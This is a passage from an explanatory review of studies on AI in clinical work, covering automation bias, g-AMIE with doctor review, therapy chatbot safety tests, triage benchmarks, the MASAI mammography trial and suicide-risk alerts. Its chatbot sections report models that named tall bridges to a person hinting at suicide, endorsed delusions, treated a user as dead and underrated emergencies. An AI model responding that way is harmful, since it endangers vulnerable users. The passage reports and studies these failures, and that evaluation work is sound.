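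Later results were better. In a trial of 92 doctors summarised by NEJM Clinician, those with GPT-4 did significantly better on five complex cases based on real patients. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the clinician's and pointed out disagreements. They tested it on 70 American physicians, using Goh and colleagues' written cases and scoring. Physicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first, 82% if they answered first, and 75% with ordinary reference sources.

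The 75% comes from the first answers of the group that judged before seeing the AI, so some of that group's improvement could reflect a second look at the case, though the gain still seems too large to dismiss. On the final diagnosis and next steps, this group's scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. AI can therefore improve the average result and still lead some physicians to worse decisions.

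In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), AI support also made radiologists better overall at distinguishing mammograms with cancer from those without. They read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. The tool scored suspicious areas much as the Nottingham one did. The Nottingham result was worse, probably because the tool there was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases.

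AI advice can have large effects on health professionals' decisions, whether it is right or wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice raised their chance of a correct decision by a factor of ten (presumably the odds, since a probability can't exceed 100%). Wrong advice lowered accuracy below its level without AI. A tool's net effect therefore depends on how often it is right and how people respond when it is wrong.

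### Tests of possible remedies

**Judging first.** Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025) used this order with real patients in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*. Twenty operators, from medical students to experienced trainee specialists, each scanned the same five volunteers with thyroid lumps. They classified each lump, ran an AI tool on the scan and then classified the lump again. The researchers inferred from each classification whether the operator would have recommended a biopsy, and compared this with the consensus of three experts.

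The biopsy recommendations were correct 69.8% of the time before operators used the AI and 69.2% after. Operators changed 11 of 90 recommendations, seven from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The average fell by less than a net loss of three correct recommendations would suggest, probably because the researchers averaged each operator's score and some data were missing. The eight students made seven of the changes, and the nine most experienced operators made one. The tool was unreliable and identified the one cancer in only 15% of scans.

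Giving their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer may have protected the operators from some of the tool's mistakes. If so, it also limited what they could gain when the tool was right. Because nobody saw the AI's answer first, the experiment can't show how much the order, rather than something else, led operators to ignore the tool.

Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's output before judging a case with physicians who judged first. Those who saw the AI's output first scored 3 points higher, but this difference could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, they scored 8.9 points higher. Physicians who judged first also took about a minute longer per case, though that difference was not statistically significant either.

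This isn't strong evidence against judging first as a safeguard. The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians who relied on it would usually do well. Judging first is meant to catch the AI's errors, so a fair test would compare the two orders on cases where the AI is wrong.

**Showing confidence.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cues about an AI's accuracy help physicians when some of its advice is wrong. In the experiment, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Physicians who saw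 these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for any remedy here, but it may overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason to expect the same mistakes from the other three models. In practice, all four models may get the same case wrong, and the traffic light could then be green for bad advice. The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light helped more, because physicians saw both or neither.

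*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations in medicine don't reliably help and can backfire, as Green concluded about government algorithms. An explanation helps only if the clinician can judge whether it is sound, and a persuasive case for a wrong diagnosis may be worse than no explanation.

**Training and warnings.** Every participant in the 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the course doesn't eliminate the problem, but not whether it reduces it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) found that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. The participants were 175 university students who pretended to be clinicians and classified coloured tissue samples, so the result may not apply to professionals.

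**Feedback.** Seeing a poor tool's mistakes may reduce clinicians' trust in it only slightly. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants got feedback after each case, and their trust fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale over 21 cases. The fall appeared in only one of the two series of cases.

Feedback from patients may be even less reliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses, and physicians tended to judge the drug more effective for them, whatever they thought about AI. The extra doses may have given physicians experience that seemed to confirm the wrong classification.

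**Time limits.** Choudhury and colleagues gave participants 45 seconds per case in one series and no fixed limit in the other. The two series contained different cases, so any difference in results could come from the cases rather than the time limit. The experiment therefore can't show how long a clinician needs to check an AI's recommendation properly.

### Differences from everyday clinical work

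Choudhury and colleagues planted errors in 11 of 21 recommendations, Qazi and colleagues in 3 of 6 in each of their two trials, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of the last 40. A service probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong this often.

If inexperienced radiologists respond as they did in Dratsch's experiment, they will rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with a tool that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 77% with a tool that is wrong 5% of the time. This assumes that they would catch the same share of the tool's errors in both cases. They might catch a smaller share when errors are rare and vigilance fades.

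Participants also know they are in an experiment. Some may look for tricks and check more carefully than they would at work, while others may check less because no patient will suffer if they are wrong. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

Written cases also remove some of the ways clinicians find errors. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, order a test, or notice at the next appointment that the treatment isn't working. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who did and did not receive a chatbot's report. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the AI's assessments, but the comparison can't show whether they caught its mistakes.

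These differences matter less for mammography, because screening readers normally judge images without meeting the woman, much as they do in an experiment. Experiments on reviewing drafted messages are also close to the real task, although a doctor who knows the patient may notice an error that a stranger would miss. Experiments differ most from practice in mental health intake, where the clinician's main way to check a summary is to talk to the patient.

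## Simulated consultations and simulated crises

To study whole conversations without putting patients at risk, researchers hire actors to play patients, send chatbots scripted messages, or have one language model play a patient while another responds. They can then give every clinician or chatbot the same case and simulate dangerous situations that are rare in clinics. One of the scripted tests below included 415 psychiatric emergencies. If 1 in 500 people who contacted a real service were in such an emergency, observing that many would take more than 200,000 contacts.

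### g-AMIE and the reviewing doctor

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used actors to test review before release. Their system, g-AMIE, is a restricted version of AMIE, Google's research AI for medical conversations. It takes a patient's history by text chat but must not give individual medical advice, which the researchers defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation (such as a drug, test or referral) tailored to that patient.

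g-AMIE divides the work among three language-model agents. The dialogue agent starts with broad questions about symptoms, medication and family history. Once it has enough information to list possible diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises the patient's answers, invites corrections and explains that a doctor will review the conversation. The guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual advice, making up to three attempts. When one actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss possible diagnoses.

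The third agent writes a note in the standard SOAP format, which has four parts: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (likely diagnoses) and plan. It also drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reviews the transcript, note and draft message side by side in a "clinician cockpit". The doctor can edit the note and the message, then approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor can use the transcript to find information missing from the note, but not information the AI never asked for.

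Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times by text, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who often work under a doctor's supervision), and once with an early-career primary care doctor. The human clinicians had to follow the same ban on advice and write the same kind of note and message. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the cases without knowing who or what had done the intake, and a separate panel of doctors scored the results.

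| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first (scored by AI) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

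g-AMIE did best on most measures, although it still missed over a third of the listed warning signs. A good clinician wouldn't necessarily ask about all of them. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked a patient's upper right abdominal pain and so considered gallbladder inflammation less likely. Its rate of invented or misremembered details was 12.5%, compared with 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 21% for the early-career doctors.

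Across all three groups, the reviewing doctors thought about 40% of the sections needed clinically significant changes. But the panel judged that their edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and made no difference in 43. Edits improved the early-career doctors' diagnoses in 12 scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 10.

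This differs from automation bias because the reviewers changed good drafts instead of accepting bad ones. Green described the same tendency among people who override government algorithms. Part of the pattern may be statistical, since a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Reviewers also cut some of g-AMIE's long explanations, and the panel may have scored the shorter notes lower. Reviewers did correct invented details and improve the recommendations for follow-up, though they tended to make the choice of tests worse. The best argument for such a review may be that it catches an occasional dangerous draft, but the study was too small to measure that.

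Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier Google study. If every case with a rejected message then needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about 33%. It could be smaller still compared with ordinary appointments, because talking is usually faster than typing. Reviewers said in interviews that reading and editing the notes took considerable effort.

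Vedadi and colleagues caution that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. The clinicians had no training in this way of working, and doctors in particular are used to discussing diagnoses and next steps during a consultation. No group of doctors held ordinary consultations, so the study can't show whether g-AMIE plus a reviewer is better than an ordinary appointment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the work.

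A later version of AMIE plans treatment over several visits. Google reported in 2026 that this version matched 21 primary care doctors in overall management reasoning, again in tests with patient actors. According to Nature Asia, the researchers said the system needed more work before clinical use.

### Therapy chatbots and people in crisis

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, tested chatbots that would act as therapists with no clinician involved. They based their criteria on ten guidelines and manuals for mental health professionals.

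In the first experiment, language models read descriptions of fictional people and answered questions about them, such as whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75%. Most models showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression, and none showed any towards people with everyday worries. These were answers to survey questions, so they may not predict how a model would respond to someone seeking help.

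In the second experiment, which was closer to therapy, the researchers wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. They sent the models each message on its own and as the next message in transcripts of real therapy sessions. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, while GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time. The models responded well to mania almost every time and to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded well to delusions only about 45% of the time. In one message, the person believed they were dead, and no model told them they were alive. In another, a person who had just lost their job asked about tall bridges. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested professional help, but then named some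 tall bridges.

Five commercial chatbots, most of them sold or presented as therapists, responded appropriately about half the time. Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, scored lowest, at around 40%, and answered the person who believed they were dead as if they had died. Each chatbot received only ten messages, so the scores for individual products are rough.

Developers have since replaced the models that Moore and colleagues tested. Newer evaluations use longer conversations, in which a chatbot may gradually come to agree with a harmful idea. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), a language model plays 30 users in repeated conversations with nine chatbots. Each user pairs one of five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis or mania, with one of six aims, such as getting approval for a risky decision. Automated judges score each turn and the whole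 conversation. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) uses scenarios written by clinicians and varies how much a simulated teenager reveals, whether they accept help and how they react when the chatbot refuses a request. Such a test could expose a chatbot that responds well when a teenager openly admits distress but misses the distress when they are guarded.

Chatbots still give simulated users harmful replies. In *SimAI* (November 2026), simulated patients got some models to endorse delusional beliefs. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, EmoAgent, in which simulated users' mental health, measured with the PHQ-9 and two scales for psychotic symptoms, deteriorated in 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots. Because a simulated user has no mood, a worse score reflects a language model's prediction of how a person would react.

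The automated scoring may be less of a weakness. The same paper reports that in VERA-MH, a safety test for mental health chatbots, an AI judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, compared with 0.77 among the clinicians themselves.

### How often chatbots underrate emergencies

In a scripted urgency test, a chatbot reads a description of someone's problem and recommends how soon they should get care. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave this test to models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok-4. They used 112 psychiatric cases, each belonging to one of four urgency levels: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, or immediate assessment.

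The models underrated 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Their responses often acknowledged that the person was deteriorating badly but cited the absence of a standard sign of emergency, such as active suicidal intent. Newer models weren't consistently better at identifying emergencies. GPT-5.4 identified the same share as GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified slightly fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its overall accuracy was 25 points higher.

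But 97% of the models' wrong answers were too urgent. The models recommended immediate assessment for 48% of the cases that needed assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Suppose 1,000 people contact a service, and 10 need assessment immediately and 100 need it within 24 to 48 hours. At these rates, a model would send about 9 of the 10 and 48 of the 100 for immediate assessment. Clinicians would have to see at least 57 people straight away instead of 10, which could use up much of the time that automated triage was supposed to save.

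This may be fairly easy to correct. The models ranked cases by urgency quite well but set their thresholds too low, and adjusting them for each model improved accuracy without causing more missed emergencies. The researchers checked this only on reworded versions of the same cases, so the adjustment may not work as well on new cases.

The models' confidence ratings would be little help to a service that wanted clinicians to check only uncertain cases. The models reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 emergencies they underrated.

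The "correct" level is open to dispute, because two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Among cases that at least three quarters of clinicians considered emergencies, the models underrated 8.1%. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a health chatbot and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which produced 960 answers. ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of 33 of 64 emergencies (52%).

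Those 64 answers came from only four cases covering two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, such as stroke and anaphylaxis, ChatGPT Health underrated none of 128. The 52% error rate therefore reflects two difficult conditions more than emergencies in general.

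The test also exposed a fault that would be hard to find in ordinary use. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a link to a crisis line. In the case of a man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that also included normal blood test results, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide. Because nothing else changed, the researchers could attribute the difference to the added results.

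Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, suspected that the test's format affected the headline figure. Ramaswamy and colleagues had required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and told it not to ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and varied the wording and the form of the answer. On the four emergency cases, the models underrated:

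| | Answer as a letter | Answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

The AI judges scored all the answers that underrated the urgency of the rewritten cases (right-hand column) as advising care within 24 to 48 hours. But the models usually advised the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a reading was high or symptoms got worse. The judges scored only the main recommendation. The doctor who checked a sample of answers considered 20 of 23 safe, and didn't agree that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

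The test format can also shift results in the opposite direction. On a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. A single figure for how often a model underrates urgency therefore means little without the exact format of the test.

The most recent results come from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which asked the consumer versions of three chatbots 150 questions each about breathing problems in July 2026. Lung specialists scored the free-text answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

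### How real patients differ from actors and scripts

Scripted messages are usually much more complete than what real patients write. Those in the psychiatric test had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed to judge urgency. Researchers disagree about which way this biases the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider their test lenient, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that a chatbot in normal use can make up for missing information by asking for it. In their test, 37% of the free-text answers included a direct question to the patient, which nobody answered.

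So far, the evidence favours Ramaswamy and colleagues. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment in which a language model gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice on its own but did far worse when real people supplied the information, because some of them left things out or misread its replies. The supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), the study of the later AMIE, cites tests in which general-purpose models were much less accurate when they had to gather the facts themselves. A system built to take histories, such as g-AMIE, may lose less accuracy. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose tests with scripted patient answers, so that chatbots can ask questions but all face the same case.

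Simulated users may also be easier to assess than real patients. *SimAI* cautions that its simulated patients may not capture the variety of real psychiatric illness, and that the quality of the simulation limits its safety findings. Real patients may hide what a script states openly, which could partly explain why staff had rated so many people who died by suicide as "low risk". A chatbot could do well on cases that mention suicidal thoughts and still miss many of the people most at risk. Text-based tests also leave out tone of voice and pace of speech.

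Simulations can't measure whether patients would ignore advice to go to hospital because of the cost, or whether their depression would improve over eight weeks of exercises. Measuring those effects requires studies with patients, which Google has begun for AMIE, with supervisors watching every conversation.

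## Randomised trials of AI in screening

A randomised trial assigns people to different kinds of care by chance and follows what happens to them. It can measure outcomes that tests with actors and scripts can't, such as how many cancers are diagnosed after a clear result. Among tasks in which AI flags findings in images, *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomised trials. The largest of these trials with results is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which enrolled about 106,000 women in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022.

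### How MASAI divided the reading

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. MASAI used AI to decide which mammograms needed the second reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, set out the procedure in 2023:

1. The hospital's imaging system assigned each mammogram at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. The women didn't know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.
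2. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer.
3. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.
4. The radiologists could see the score throughout. If it was 8 or higher, they looked at the images first without the program's marks and then with them.
5. They cleared the woman, recalled her, or took the case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. An extra flag picked out the riskiest 1% of mammograms, and the researchers told readers to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

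A person read every mammogram in the AI group. Among the first 80,000 women, 92% of the mammograms in that group scored 1 to 9 and went to a single reader.

Lång and colleagues deliberately showed readers the score before they judged the image, which Amoei and colleagues advise against, "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected readers to recall fewer healthy women when told the risk was low, and to miss fewer cancers when told it was high. They concluded that the bias did no harm because the rate of false alarms stayed the same. This is weak evidence, since a reader who misses a cancer because of its low score doesn't cause a false alarm. Such a cancer is found only later, so the trial's main result required two years of follow-up.

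### Cancers found at screening and cancers found later

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported how many cancers the readers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

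| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Readers with AI found 29% more cancers than those without it, with almost the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity was higher with AI at all ages and levels of breast density. In extremely dense breasts, where tumours are hard to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

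Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help women, though. Screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis, and treating those does only harm. The number of interval cancers is a better measure, because these tend to be aggressive and have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening. Some grow too fast to show on the previous mammogram, but Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had already looked highly suspicious on it. If AI helps readers find dangerous cancers sooner, the number of interval cancers should fall.

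Compared with the other group, the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and 11 fewer diagnosed later in the two-year follow-up. That is 65 more in total, although random assignment should have made the true numbers about equal. Many of the extra cancers may be ones that would otherwise have surfaced after the two years, which would be a benefit. Others may reflect overdiagnosis or chance.

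The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and the AI group had no more of the lowest grade than the other group. About half of the extra in situ cancers were the highest grade.

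The improvement in sensitivity should be interpreted with the same caution. The researchers divided the number of cancers found at screening by the total of those and the interval cancers, so every overdiagnosed cancer raises the sensitivity. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

### What "non-inferior" means

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its main aim was to check that AI-supported reading, with much less human work, didn't lead to many more interval cancers than ordinary reading. Before the trial started, the researchers set the limit at 20% more, weighing the risk of missed cancers against the saving in work. At the rate in the ordinary group, that would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

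The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just below the limit, so AI-supported reading passed. But the interval includes no difference, so the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstated the result by presenting the 12% as an established reduction.

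The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group. Gommers and colleagues reported these counts only descriptively, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

Even so, this is better evidence about safety than the laboratory experiments could provide, because the program made mistakes at its normal rate. Some of MASAI's readers may have overlooked cancers that the program failed to mark, as the Nottingham readers did. If so, the cancers it helped them find seem to have offset the ones they missed.

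### How much radiologist time the trial saved

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Lång and colleagues estimated the time this saved, rather than measuring it, using data from the first 80,000 women. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, the 36,886 readings avoided in the AI group would have taken one radiologist 4.6 months.

Only half of the women were in that group. If AI had supported the reading for all of them, it would have saved about nine months of work over the 15 and a half months of enrolment, or roughly 0.6 of a full-time post. Sixteen radiologists shared the reading, so each would have gained a few hours a month. The true saving may be smaller, because most of the avoided readings were second readings of low-risk images, which probably take less time than average.

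The trial didn't test what a hospital would do with this time. Gommers told ecancer that the results do "not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram. Gommers suggested that radiologists could spend the time on other clinical work. Hospitals also have to pay for the software, and the Taipei Times (2026) reported that an economic analysis was still under way in January 2026.

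### Leaving low-risk mammograms unread

The Spanish study AITIC went further than MASAI by letting the AI clear low-risk mammograms without any human reading. It used the same version of Transpara as MASAI on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reported that two radiologists, with AI support, read the remaining mammograms. The researchers applied both this method and ordinary double reading to the same women, rather than randomising them, and compared the results.

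| | MASAI | AITIC |
|---|---|---|
| Readers for low-risk mammograms | One | None |
| Readers for the highest-risk mammograms | Two | Two |
| Change in radiologists' reading work | −44% | −64% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, without and with AI | 5.0 and 6.4 | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Share of women recalled, without and with AI | 1.9% and 2.1% | 4.8% and 5.5% |

AI saved more reading in the AITIC trial than in MASAI, but it also led to more recalls. For every 1,000 women screened in AITIC, screening with AI found one more cancer than screening without it and recalled seven more women, so six of the seven extra recalls were false alarms. In MASAI, the difference in recalls was small enough to be due to chance.

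AITIC's paired design also limits what the trial can show about safety, because radiologists read every woman's mammogram under the ordinary method and nobody depended on the AI alone. Comparing interval cancers would require separate groups of women, as in MASAI. The researchers warned that a programme would need extra quality checks if a large share of its images went unseen by any radiologist, according to Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*.

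MASAI gives some idea of what a programme would lose by dropping the single reader. These are the results for the AI group in the first analysis:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Leaving mammograms that the AI scored 1 to 7 unread would have removed about two thirds of the readings that remained in the AI group, but missed 6 of the 244 cancers found. At 50 mammograms an hour, a radiologist finds about one cancer per 100 hours of reading these images, compared with one per four hours for those scored 8 or 9. A health service could reasonably decide that the 100 hours would do more good elsewhere, but it would knowingly miss some cancers that it now finds.

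It would also need another way to deal with symptoms. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of recalls were for symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. Software that analyses only the image can't take these reports into account, so someone should still read them even when nobody reads the mammogram.

### Using AI to offer more scans

In ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, AI added work instead of removing it. MRI finds more tumours than mammography but takes too many resources to offer to everyone (Gudmundsson, 2026, *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*). The trial therefore used AI to pick out women who had a clear mammogram but might still be at high risk. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that those who had an extra MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times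 lower.

A screening service may not be able to use that figure to predict the effect of inviting women to a scan, because some won't come. In the Dutch DENSE trial of MRI for women with extremely dense breasts, interval cancers fell by 50% among women invited and by more than 80% among those who had the scan, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. ScreenTrustMRI compared only women whom the AI had already selected, so it measures the value of MRI for them, not whether AI selects women better than another method would.

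The trial and MASAI show that the effect of AI on staffing depends on what a programme uses it for. A programme can use the same kind of risk score to remove a second reading or to add a scan that someone has to carry out and interpret.

### Other software, other countries and later years

As of January 2026, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammogram reading with results, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI program, and updating the program could change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that readers had found at screening,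 up from 87.1%, but the share for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. The improvement was in cancers that readers were already finding, so the update would do little for women whose cancers are missed at screening.

A program can also behave differently at a new site. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, where it ran alongside normal screening without affecting anyone's care. The live images differed enough from the earlier ones that the researchers had to adjust the threshold for flagging a case. A similar but smaller shift occurred in MASAI. Transpara's developers had designed it to give a score of 10 to about a tenth of mammograms, but it gave that score to only 7% of those in the first analysis. The score determines which mammograms get a second reader, so a shift like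 this changes the workload and the amount of checking without anyone deciding to do so.

A programme that let less experienced staff read alone might get worse results than MASAI. Of the trial's 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and the researchers let only those with more than two years read alone. Lång and colleagues also warned that readers might come to rely too much on AI once trials had shown it to be safe. Enrolment lasted 20 months, which is too short to show how reading with AI affects radiologists over ten years, or how it affects those who use it from the start of their training.

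Other randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK, according to ScienceBlog. England launched the largest study so far, EDITH, in November 2026. It will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will cost £10 million over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

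Even a study of that size may not settle whether AI reduces interval cancers. With 700,000 women in two equal groups and the same rate of interval cancers as in MASAI, the trial would have only a slightly better than even chance of a statistically significant result if AI prevented 12% of these cancers. It would be much better at ruling out a serious increase, which is probably what a programme short of radiologists most needs to know.

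### Suicide-risk alerts

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how to get clinicians to act on an AI warning of suicide risk. The trial ran for six months in three groups of neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Some neurological illnesses, such as Huntington's disease, carry a higher risk of suicide, but these clinics didn't routinely ask every patient about it.

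When a patient checked in, a statistical model used their diagnoses, medication, past visits and demographic details to estimate their risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. If the estimate was 2% or higher, the system randomly chose one of two alerts for the clinician. An interrupting alert opened a window on the screen. A passive alert put the words "elevated suicide risk score" in the patient's summary panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see more. In both cases, the clinician decided whether to assess the patient.

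| | Interrupting alert (289 visits) | Passive alert (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The way the alert appeared therefore made a tenfold difference to how often clinicians chose to act on the same prediction. A hospital could truthfully say that its clinicians review the model's warnings under either design, but with the passive alert they would nearly always take no action. A year earlier, without any alerts, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of patients with similar predicted risk. This comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't prove that the passive alert made things worse, but there is no sign that the alert helped.

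The lower row of the table probably better reflects what patients received. When clinicians responded to an interrupting alert by clicking to say they would assess the patient, they documented an assessment only about half of the time. Some may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked only to close the alert.

The alerts interrupted clinicians 289 times, and 168 of those interruptions didn't lead to a decision to assess. There were between four and five interruptions for each documented assessment. The 71 clinicians averaged only about four interruptions each over six months, too few to show whether they would start to ignore the alerts. The model flagged 8% of all visits. If every flag opened a window, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would get one or two interruptions daily, on top of alerts about drugs, tests and other matters. Routine screening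 would require the doctor to ask all 20 patients.

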